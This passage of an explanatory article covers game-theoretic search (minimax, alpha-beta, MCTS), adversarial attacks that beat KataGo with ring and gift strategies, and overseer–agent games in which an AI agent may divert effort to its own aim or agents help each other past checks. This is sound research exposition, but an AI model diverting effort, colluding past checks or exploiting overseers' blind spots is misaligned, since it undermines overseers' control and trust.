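# Game-theoretic models of AI agents facing opponents with partly opposed interests

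## The classical model of play against an opponent

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose outcome depends on the actions of more than one party. Each party is a player, a strategy is a player's complete plan for every possible situation, and a payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a player. Computer scientists applied part of this theory early on to make programs play chess. In their method, called adversarial search, the program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent plays as well as possible.

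Researchers in AI safety now also apply game theory to encounters between an AI agent and its overseer, and between AI agents that act for different people. An overseer is a human, or a system acting for the human, who can check, correct or stop the agent. In most of these encounters, the two sides want some of the same things, unlike chess players during a game. The chess model is still the natural starting point because it has the cleanest results and it is fairly easy to see which assumption each result depends on.

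### Game trees and four assumptions

A game tree shows every way a game could continue from a given position. The root is that position, each branch is a legal move to a new position, and each leaf is a final position, where the rules determine the payoffs.

*Adversarial Search*, a set of university lecture notes, lists four conditions that define the simplest games of this kind. The game has two players, and they take turns. It is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss, possibly after rescaling the payoffs. The players also have perfect information, so whoever moves knows everything that has happened so far. Chess meets all four conditions, with payoffs of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that card games do not, and neither does Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players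 cannot see each other's pieces. Backgammon is a milder exception because it adds dice. Chance is the easiest complication to handle, because a program can average over the rolls.

### Working out a minimax value by hand

In a simple three-move game, Max goes left or right, Min replies, and Max then chooses between two endings. Each ending gives Max a numerical payoff. Min's payoff is the negative of Max's, so Min wants Max's payoff to be as low as possible.

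| Max's first move | Min's reply | Endings open to Max | Value after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | 3 or 5 | 5 |
| Left | b | 6 or 1 | 6 |
| Right | c | 0 or 4 | 4 |
| Right | d | 9 or 2 | 9 |

The calculation starts at the last move, where Max takes the better of the two endings in each case, which gives the last column. One step earlier, it is Min's turn. After Left, Min compares 5 with 6 and picks reply a, so Left is worth 5. After Right, Min compares 4 with 9 and picks c, so Right is worth 4. At the root, Max compares 5 with 4 and picks Left, so the minimax value of the game is 5. Max never gets the 9 that made Right look attractive, because Min would have to choose it over the 4.

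The general rule applies the same step repeatedly. The value of a leaf is its payoff. The value of any other position is the largest value among the positions one move on if Max is to move, and the smallest if Min is. Shannon worked through a similar case in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black replies as well as possible, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White should play the first.

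A program does not need to examine every leaf. If it has already found that reply a makes Left worth 5, and then finds the ending worth 6 under reply b, it can skip the other ending there. Max can get at least 6 under b, so Min will not choose it. Under Right, once the program finds that reply c limits Max to 4, it can skip the rest of the branch because Left is already worth 5. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, skips three of the eight leaves. With well-ordered moves, according to *Adversarial Search*, it can double the depth that a program reaches in a given time. It works only because the program can infer Min's preferences directly from Max's numbers.

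Chess is too large to search to the end. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and games of 40 moves a side, which gives roughly $10^{120}$ variations. A machine that checked one per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Practical programs therefore stop the search early and replace the true value of an unfinished position with an estimate from an evaluation function.

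### What the assumptions buy

In the classical model, each position has a single value. In the small game, Max has a strategy (go left, then take the better ending) that yields at least 5 whatever Min does, and Min has a strategy (a after Left, c after Right) that concedes at most 5 whatever Max does. The value of the position is therefore 5, regardless of who is playing or what they believe about each other. By the same reasoning, in every chess position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Shannon imagined that two players of unlimited intellect would look at the board, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

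The idea that a position has an objective value predates computers. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, asked whether one could define a winning position in chess without appealing to notions like the "perfect player", and his answer underlies the three classes above. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it, though textbooks often credit him with this method of working back from the end of a game. Zermelo cared more about how long a forced win can take, and argued that it never needs more moves than there are positions. His proof had a gap, which Dénes Kőnig noticed and László Kalmár later closed. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, von Neumann (1928) introduced the question of how a player should act to get a good result, and proved the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum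 games. Shannon turned the theory into a plan for a computer program that searches a limited number of moves ahead.

The second benefit is that Max is guaranteed 5 against any opponent, even one who has read Max's plans in advance. This guarantee is unusually strong, and it is the model's main attraction for anyone worried about a capable adversary. However, minimax play doesn't make the most of a weak opponent. If Min is careless and would answer Right with d, Max misses a payoff of 9 by going left. But if Max goes right, a best-responding Min holds Max to 4, one less than the value of the game. Game theorists call this shortfall the strategy's exploitability.

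Because the game is zero-sum, a single number can express a position's value for both players, and a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's. With perfect information, the search can value a position without considering how the players reached it or what they suspect. Turn-taking fixes the order in which the program maximises and minimises, and Shannon stressed that this order matters. Strict alternation is convenient but not necessary, as long as only one player moves at a time.

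The restriction to two players matters because the zero-sum condition alone implies very little about a game with three or more. Drabent notes in *Beyond Zero-Sum*, a slide deck on games with mixed motives, that one can make any game zero-sum by adding a dummy player who absorbs the difference in payoffs. The extra player doesn't change how the others should behave.

### Equilibrium, and games outside the classical model

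Analyzing what happens when an assumption fails requires a solution concept that does not rely on opposed interests. The standard one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The usual first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the version given in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a zero-sum game, two players can never both prefer one outcome to another.

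The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game, a game with no restriction on how the players' payoffs relate. It is also a mixed-motive game, a general-sum game in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games lack the guarantee that equilibrium strategies chosen separately will form an equilibrium together, as another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Meeting at the opera gives the opera lover a payoff of 2 and the football lover 1, meeting at the football reverses these payoffs, and missing each other gives both 0. Both ways of meeting are equilibria, but if each person plays their part of a different one, they end up in different places.

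The third benefit of the classical assumptions is that players in a two-player zero-sum game cannot end up with mismatched equilibrium strategies. These strategies are interchangeable: any equilibrium strategy of one player, paired with any equilibrium strategy of the other, forms an equilibrium with the same value. John Nash remarked in *Equilibrium Points in n Person Games* (1950) that any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, and that this need not hold in general. A chess player can therefore compute one equilibrium strategy without considering which one the opponent has computed, whereas the two people planning an evening have to consider each other's choice.

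A player in any game, zero-sum or not, has a security value, the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the others do. In the evening game it is only 2/3, which a player can guarantee by going to their own favourite with probability 1/3. Both players get more than that if they meet at either place, so outside zero-sum games the security value may be a poor guide to what a player could achieve.

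Both the 2/3 and the general form of the minimax theorem depend on choosing at random. A mixed strategy picks among moves with set probabilities. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Any predictable choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it. If players could only choose fixed moves, the one who wants a match could guarantee no more than −1, and the other could not be sure of holding that player below +1, so the game would have no single value. If both toss their coins fairly, each guarantees an average of 0, which is the game's value. Von Neumann's theorem shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value when mixed strategies are allowed, including games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. Players do not need to randomise in games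 with perfect information where they move one at a time.

In games with several moves, a Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose a newcomer can stay out of a market, which gives the newcomer 0 and the established firm 2, or enter it. After entry, the firm either starts a price war, which gives each −1, or shares the market, which gives each 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the firm to plan to fight any entry, because neither gains by changing its plan alone and the firm never has to carry out its threat. But if the newcomer did enter, the firm would get 2 points more by sharing than by fighting. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because it must remain an equilibrium from every position in the game. Here, the newcomer enters and the firm shares. With perfect information, backward induction finds these equilibria, so the hand calculation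 above produced one. Requiring subgame perfection can change the players' payoffs in general-sum games, as it does here, but it cannot change the value of a zero-sum game.

In a common-payoff game, the opposite extreme from chess, all players receive the same payoff. Their interests don't conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate. In one example, two agents each pick one of three actions without consulting each other. Both receive 10 if they both pick the first, 6 if they both pick the second and 4 if they both pick the third. They each receive −20 if one picks the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. Garrido-Merchán calculates that an agent whose partner is still choosing at random can expect −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. Two agents that learn separately from such estimates settle on the third action and receive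 4 each instead of 10.

Finally, a Markov game is played over many steps in which the players' actions determine rewards and the next state. The simplest examples barely use that freedom. Let play switch back and forth between two states, whatever the players do. In the first state they play matching pennies, worth 0 to the first player. In the second they play a different zero-sum game, worth 1. If each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the values of the two states satisfy

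$$V_1 = 0 + 0.9\,V_2, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 0.9\,V_1,$$

which gives about 4.74 and 5.26. Each state still has one value, and in two-player zero-sum Markov games with discounting it always does. Garrido-Merchán also scores one particular pair of fixed strategies in this game, and the first player collects 6.71 from the first state. That is more than the value only because the second player is not responding well. A score against one particular opponent can therefore flatter a strategy, which is something to remember when an AI system has only ever trained against copies of itself.

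### The assumptions applied to AI agents

Each assumption is a claim about an AI agent's situation that can be true in one deployment and false in another. The zero-sum assumption matters most. Drabent observes that when interests are opposed, "safe" play clearly means play that no opponent can exploit, but that with mixed motives the word could describe anything from a paranoid agent to a cooperative one.

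| Assumption | An overseer supervising an AI agent | Two AI agents dealing with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | One overseer faces one agent, and nobody else affects the result. The assumption fails if several agents can help each other past a check, or if developer and user want different things from the same agent. | No third agent can join in, offer a better deal or side with one of the two. An open marketplace of agents breaks this at once. |
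| Zero-sum payoffs | Whatever the agent gains, the overseer loses. This may suit a narrow contest over whether a forbidden act slips past a check. It leaves out the useful work that gave the overseer a reason to run the agent. | The agents divide a fixed amount. If some deal is better for both than no deal, the assumption fails, and with it the clear meaning of "safe" that Drabent describes. |
| Perfect information | The overseer sees every step the agent has taken, and the agent knows of every check so far. An overseer in that position would have little need for audits. | Each agent sees everything the other has done that bears on the deal, including any private instructions or side agreements. |
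| Alternating moves | The agent proposes a step, the overseer approves or refuses, and only then does the agent act. An agent that takes hundreds of actions between reviews does not fit. | Offers and counter-offers come one at a time. Sealed bids, or two agents changing the same system at once, do not fit. |

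## Judging unfinished positions when one side's gain is the other's loss

When a program stops its search early, it uses an evaluation function to estimate the value of the positions it has reached. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) call this a value function in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, and explain that in games with perfect information it replaces the part of the game tree beyond that point. The program takes maxima and minima over the estimates as if they were final payoffs, so any error in them can affect its choice of move.

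### From weighted sums to learned networks

Shannon's evaluation function of 1950 was a weighted sum of features that a person can read off the board. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. White loses half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The program works out the same total for Black and subtracts it. If White has a rook against a bishop and a pawn, five more legal moves than Black and one more isolated pawn, the score is 5 − 4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, as if White were simply a pawn ahead. In general,

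$$E(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_n f_n(s),$$

where each $f_i$ measures one feature of the position $s$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Because the game is zero-sum, Black's evaluation is just $-E(s)$. Games with mixed interests need a separate estimate for each player, which a later section takes up.

A sum like this gives a rook its 5 points even if White's own pawns will trap it for the rest of the game. Programmers can add a feature for trapped rooks, but they have to think of it first. A neural network instead takes the whole board as input, and training adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match game results or another program's evaluations. The training system for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, can draw on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

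A learned network can still be badly wrong about patterns that rarely occur in its training data. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives an example from Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups. In one problem, Black can save a group by letting White capture several stones and then capturing back. On a scale from −1 (losing) to 1 (winning), the network rated one position at 0.99 for White and the next at −0.61 for Black, although a solver had found that Black's group survives. The paper suggests the training data may have contained too few such patterns.

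### How one wrong estimate changes the move

Suppose White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the program scores the six resulting positions in pawns. It scores five correctly, but in the sixth it counts a bishop that White is certain to lose.

| White's move | Black's reply | Correct value | Program's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | a2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | b1 | 2 | 2 |
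| B | b2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | c1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | c2 | 6 | 6 |

Black can actually hold White to 1 after A, 2 after B and 0 after C, so White should play B. But the program estimates C at 3, which makes it look best, so it plays C. Black answers c1, and White ends up two pawns worse off than after B.

The same three-pawn overestimate would do no harm in most other positions. It changes the chosen move only if it falls on a1 or c1. On a2, b2 or c2 it affects a reply that Black would not choose anyway, and on b1 it only makes the best move look better. An accuracy figure averaged over all six positions would not show this difference, but a hostile opponent, who helps to decide which positions arise, could exploit it.

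### Why alpha-beta pruning needs opposed interests

Alpha-beta pruning, the shortcut described in the previous section, keeps two bounds based on the moves examined so far. Alpha is the lowest value White can be held to, and beta is the highest value Black has to allow White. Once alpha is at least as large as beta, the program can stop searching the current position, since one of the players will avoid it.

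If the program starts with B, using the correct values above, it finds 2 and 4, so alpha becomes 2. It then examines A and finds 1 for reply a1. Black can hold White to 1 there, less than the 2 White can get from B, so the program skips a2. It skips c2 for the same reason after finding 0 at c1, so it examines four of the six positions. In the order c2, c1, a2, a1, b2, b1, it would have had to examine all six. The saving grows quickly with depth. With 30 moves per position and a search six half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one player), a full search evaluates 729 million positions, and alpha-beta with perfect move ordering evaluates about 54,000.

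The program skips a2 because, in a zero-sum game, Black would prefer it to a1 only if it left White with less than 1, which would make A even worse for White. If the game is not zero-sum, a1 might give Black a payoff of 0 and a2 might give Black 5. Black would then play a2, White would get 3, and A would be better for White than B. The program would miss this because it skips a2, the position in which both players do well. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006) note in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* that researchers have found pruning methods for games with more than two players, but none as effective as alpha-beta is with two.

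### The horizon effect

A fixed depth limit can stop the search in the middle of an exchange. If the last half-move is White's queen taking a defended pawn, a count of the pieces puts White one point up. On the next half-move, Black takes the queen and White is eight points down. Shannon warned that an evaluation function makes sense only in fairly quiet positions.

Quiescence search deals with this by continuing past the limit, but only with captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves. At each step, the player to move may also decline every capture and accept the current evaluation. In the example, White's score is +1 if Black declines and −8 if Black captures. Capturing is better for Black, so the program passes −8 up the tree.

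The horizon effect is harder to fix. Suppose White's bishop has no escape and Black will win it within six half-moves. A program that searches six half-moves can give away a pawn with a threat that Black must answer. This pushes the loss of the bishop past the search limit, so the program counts a loss of one point instead of three. A move later it does the same with another pawn. It eventually loses the bishop and both pawns. Quiescence search may not help, because the position at the cut-off can look calm. Programmers reduce the problem by searching forcing lines more deeply, but a loss can still fall beyond the new limit.

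### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Searching deeper usually helps in chess, but no theorem guarantees that it always does. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper search makes decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) traces the phenomenon back to their work.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that every position offers two moves and is either a win or a loss for the player to move, that the values of sibling positions are independent, and that the evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at every depth. A position is a loss only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A program searching one level ahead has to judge both correctly to recognise the loss, which it does 81% of the time, so it mistakes 19% of losses for wins. If about 62% of positions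 at every level are wins, it mistakes about 7% of wins for losses, and the overall error rate rises from 10% without search to 11.7% after one level, 14.1% after two and 16.0% after three. With 30 moves per position, the program would mistake 96% of losses for wins after a single level.

Pathology is rare in real games because they break these assumptions. In 2010, Nau and colleagues combined earlier explanations into three conditions. Pathology is worst when positions have many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation function can output only a few distinct values. A typical chess move changes the position only a little, and a fine-grained score distinguishes a small advantage from a large one. Nau and colleagues still found pathology in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

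Another suggested cause is that wins in the artificial games appear only at the bottom of the tree. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), an older paper that went online that year, tested this by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom level, but this pathology disappeared when the function recognised wins at various levels. This fits the calculation above, since recognising a win with certainty replaces an estimate with an exact value.

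### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

Alpha-beta programs played Go poorly for decades because Go has far more moves per position than chess and simple counts are a poor guide to who is ahead. The programs that overcame this combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that extends the tree further along promising moves. The best-known is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Its network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program repeats the following steps, typically hundreds or thousands of times.

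1. It walks down the tree built so far. In each position $s$, it takes the move $a$ with the highest score
$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$
Here $Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is its policy probability, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
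3. It passes the network's value back up the path, reversing the sign at each level because one player's gain is the other's loss, and updates the averages.

The program repeats these steps until its budget runs out, then plays the move it has tried most often. The budget is usually a number of passes through the steps, called visits.

For example, suppose $c = 1$ and there are two moves, X and Y. X has a policy probability of 0.7, 12 visits and an average of 0.10. Y has a policy probability of 0.3, 4 visits and an average of 0.20. Their scores are 0.10 + 0.7 × 4/13 = 0.32 and 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.44, so the search visits Y next. If that visit returns −0.30, Y's average falls to 0.10 and its score to 0.31, which is below X's score, so the search returns to X.

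*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same type. The network's policy output learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and its value output learns to predict who wins the self-play games. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn produces better training data.

This method neglects moves to which the network gives a low probability, without first proving, as alpha-beta does, that they can be ignored. After 1,600 visits, a move with a policy probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.04 in the formula above, so the search may never try it, even if it is the only reply that refutes the program's plan.

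### Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker that could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

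The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, and they trained a new attacker. This one exploited a more serious weakness by letting KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounding and capturing the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best humans. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

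KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. The network seems to have learned to count liberties by moving along a group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates a doomed group as safe. This shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so training does little to replace it with a better method.

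The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One team member, a Go expert, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games online without computer help, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives their results and earlier ones from Wang and colleagues.

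| Defending program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
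| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked against the attack it was built for and failed against a retrained attacker. The defences still made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won few at 4,096. More search also helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker still won most of its 50 games at that setting.

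The gift attack exploits a separate weakness. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. One commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments, suspected a horizon effect. KataGo's developer disagreed, calling it a blind spot only two or three moves deep, in which the network's outputs don't change when the repetition rule does. That would explain why extra search fixes this weakness more easily than it fixes the ring.

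The transformer result is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistake. Architecture may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer blocks and reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70% to 24%. That figure covers only the existing attacker, and in Go new attackers have been the harder test.

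The question is topical again because KataGo's official training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The project's announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models but report no tests against adversaries, and nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. Given the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate, there is little reason to assume the new networks are safe.

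### Average strength and exploitability

Two different standards are in play here. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines superhuman play as beating humans or strong programs, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. An agent can win nearly all its games and still fail the second standard. Exploitability measures how badly. In the notation of *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the exploitability of player $i$'s strategy $\sigma_i$ is

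$$\max_{\sigma_{-i}} u_{-i}(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) - v_{-i}^*,$$

the most that any opponent can win against it, minus what that opponent would get under equilibrium play. A win rate averages over the opponents a program happens to have met. Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, so one overlooked strategy is enough to make it large.

Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ positions, but any successful attack gives a lower bound on it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both sides play each colour equally often, the game's value is 0 by symmetry. An attacker that wins 97% of its games averages 0.94 out of a possible 1. By this measure, KataGo was close to maximally exploitable even though, at the time, it beat every human who played normal Go.

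It was reasonable to hope that ordinary self-play would produce robust agents, because idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Go should also have been a favourable case, because the game is zero-sum, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the defender is much stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended applications. The inference seems sound, but their attackers could practise at length against a frozen copy of the defender, and an operator who updates a system while people are attacking it might do better. Other training methods, such as keeping a varied population of opponents, might also help.

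### Playing for an advantage against a weaker opponent

Even a perfect minimax player misses chances against a weak opponent, as Max did in the three-move game of the previous section. Sturtevant and Bowling give an example from the checkers program Chinook. Observers thought Chinook was winning, but the program had proved that the line was a draw. It then made a move that led to an obvious draw, which looked like a bug. All drawing moves had the same minimax value, and Chinook had no way to prefer the one most likely to provoke a mistake.

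Chess engines have used a crude remedy called a contempt setting, which scores a draw as slightly bad for the engine. Suppose an engine can repeat moves for a draw, worth 0, or play on in a position it evaluates at −0.2 pawns. It would normally take the draw, but with contempt set to half a pawn, the draw counts as −0.5 and the engine plays on. This often helps against a weak player but is a mistake against a strong one. Since the penalty for the engine is an equal bonus for the opponent, the tree stays zero-sum and alpha-beta still works. More detailed opponent models have fared worse. According to Sturtevant and Bowling, they require advance knowledge of the opponent, and in two-player games their benefit did not make up for the reduced search depth.

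Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without a knight or even a queen, make the problem more obvious. Suppose every move loses against perfect play. One move loses against any reply, while another sets a trap that the opponent will miss 20% of the time, and the engine wins when the opponent misses it. Against this opponent, the trap is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. But both moves have a minimax value of −1, so an ordinary engine does not rank the trap higher and may trade pieces into a hopeless ending. Versions of Leela Chess Zero built for odds games have to allow for human error, much as the Go attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

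The best move can depend on the opponent even when the engine isn't losing. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position from Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, where a risky tactic wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. The tactic is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a quiet endgame would probably beat a much weaker one without the risk. Obscuro, the program discussed in the paper, was deliberately designed to play for equilibrium regardless of the opponent.

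A restricted Nash response is a compromise in which the program prepares for an opponent who follows a predicted strategy with probability $p$ and plays freely otherwise. In the three-move game, going left guaranteed Max 5, while going right gave 9 against a careless Min and 4 against a good one. If the prediction is a careless Min, going right is worth $9p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 5p$, which exceeds 5 when $p$ is above 0.2. Compared with going left, Max gains four points if Min is careless and loses one if Min plays well.

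## How far interests are opposed, and what a zero-sum model costs when they are not

The rules of chess fix the payoffs, so the designer of a chess program knows what its opponent will want. No such rules fix an AI agent's payoffs, so before relying on minimax, an overseer has to consider whether they are the reverse of its own and how much it could lose by assuming they are.

### A test for strict opposition

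Adding up the payoffs is a poor test of how far interests are opposed. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, where Alice gets 100 if the coins match and Bob gets 1 if they differ. The payoffs sum to 100 in some outcomes and 1 in others, but the forum post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that this is still the ordinary game. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change that player's choices.

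A better test is to plot each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. The game is zero-sum after rescaling if all the points lie on a straight line that slopes downwards:

$$u_{\text{agent}} = \mu - \lambda\, u_{\text{overseer}}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Alice and Bob pass, because Bob's payoff is always 1 minus a hundredth of Alice's.

Game theorists also use a definition that seems less strict, because it restricts only the direction of payoff changes, not their size. A two-player game is strictly competitive if any change in the players' mixed strategies that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's. Robert Aumann wrote in a 1987 survey that such games are zero-sum games with rescaled payoffs, but he gave no proof, and neither did the textbooks that made the same claim. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, gave two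 proofs in 2009.

In outline, one of their proofs starts by flipping the sign of the agent's payoffs and rescaling both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1. If the game is strictly competitive, the two sets of payoffs must then match at the best and worst outcomes. Suppose they differ elsewhere, and let X be the outcome with the widest gap. By randomising between the strategies that lead to the best and worst outcomes, the players can give the overseer the same expected payoff it gets at X. The agent must then also be indifferent between X and the randomisation, so the average gap under the randomisation must equal the gap at X. But that average includes the best outcome, where there is no gap, so it must be smaller than the gap at X. This is a contradiction, so the two sets of payoffs must match at every outcome.

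The proof needs mixed strategies. In one game, the first row contains the outcomes (3,0) and (0,3), and the second row contains (0,3) and (2,2). The players rank these outcomes in opposite orders. Yet if the first player picks the top row and the second tosses a coin to choose a column, each expects a payoff of 1.5, and both would prefer (2,2). Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that opposition between fixed choices does not in general carry over to randomised ones. They also extend the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies.

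A game fails the test if both sides rank even one pair of outcomes the same way, for instance if overseer and agent would both rather see a task finished than lose the work in a crash. A fixed budget doesn't make a game zero-sum. Two agents may share a limited amount of computing time, so that neither can use an hour the other has taken, but one may need that hour badly while the other has little use for it. The forum post recommends saying "zero-sum in" some resource in such cases, because people who hear only "zero-sum" tend to use minimax.

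### An overseer who can delegate or restrict

Suppose an overseer can delegate a job to an AI agent with broad access, or restrict the agent to a small, closed-off part of the job. The agent can cooperate or divert some of its effort to its own aim. Each cell lists the overseer's payoff first.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer delegates | 4, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Overseer restricts | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

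The game fails the test, since both sides prefer the payoffs (4, 2) to (1, 1). An overseer who models it as zero-sum looks only at its own payoffs and expects the agent to choose whatever is worst for the overseer. Delegating could bring −2, while restricting always brings 1, so the overseer restricts. Randomising does not help, because delegating with probability $p$ yields an expected payoff of $1 - 3p$ if the agent diverts, which is below 1 for any $p > 0$.

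Nash equilibrium leads to the same cell for a different reason. Diverting gains the agent one point whatever the overseer does, and the overseer's best response is to restrict. Both players end up with 1, and this is the only equilibrium. The zero-sum model wrongly assumes that the agent diverts to hurt the overseer rather than to gain a point, but in this game the error leaves the overseer no worse off than equilibrium play would. The larger loss is that the players miss the 4, 2 outcome, which neither can reach by changing only its own choice.

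### Separating the shared interest from the conflict

How much of this game is conflict? Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If $A$ holds the overseer's payoffs and $B$ the agent's, then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

The first part gives both players the average of their payoffs. The second records how far each is above or below that average.

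| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate, cooperate | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Delegate, divert | −2, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Restrict, cooperate | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Restrict, divert | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

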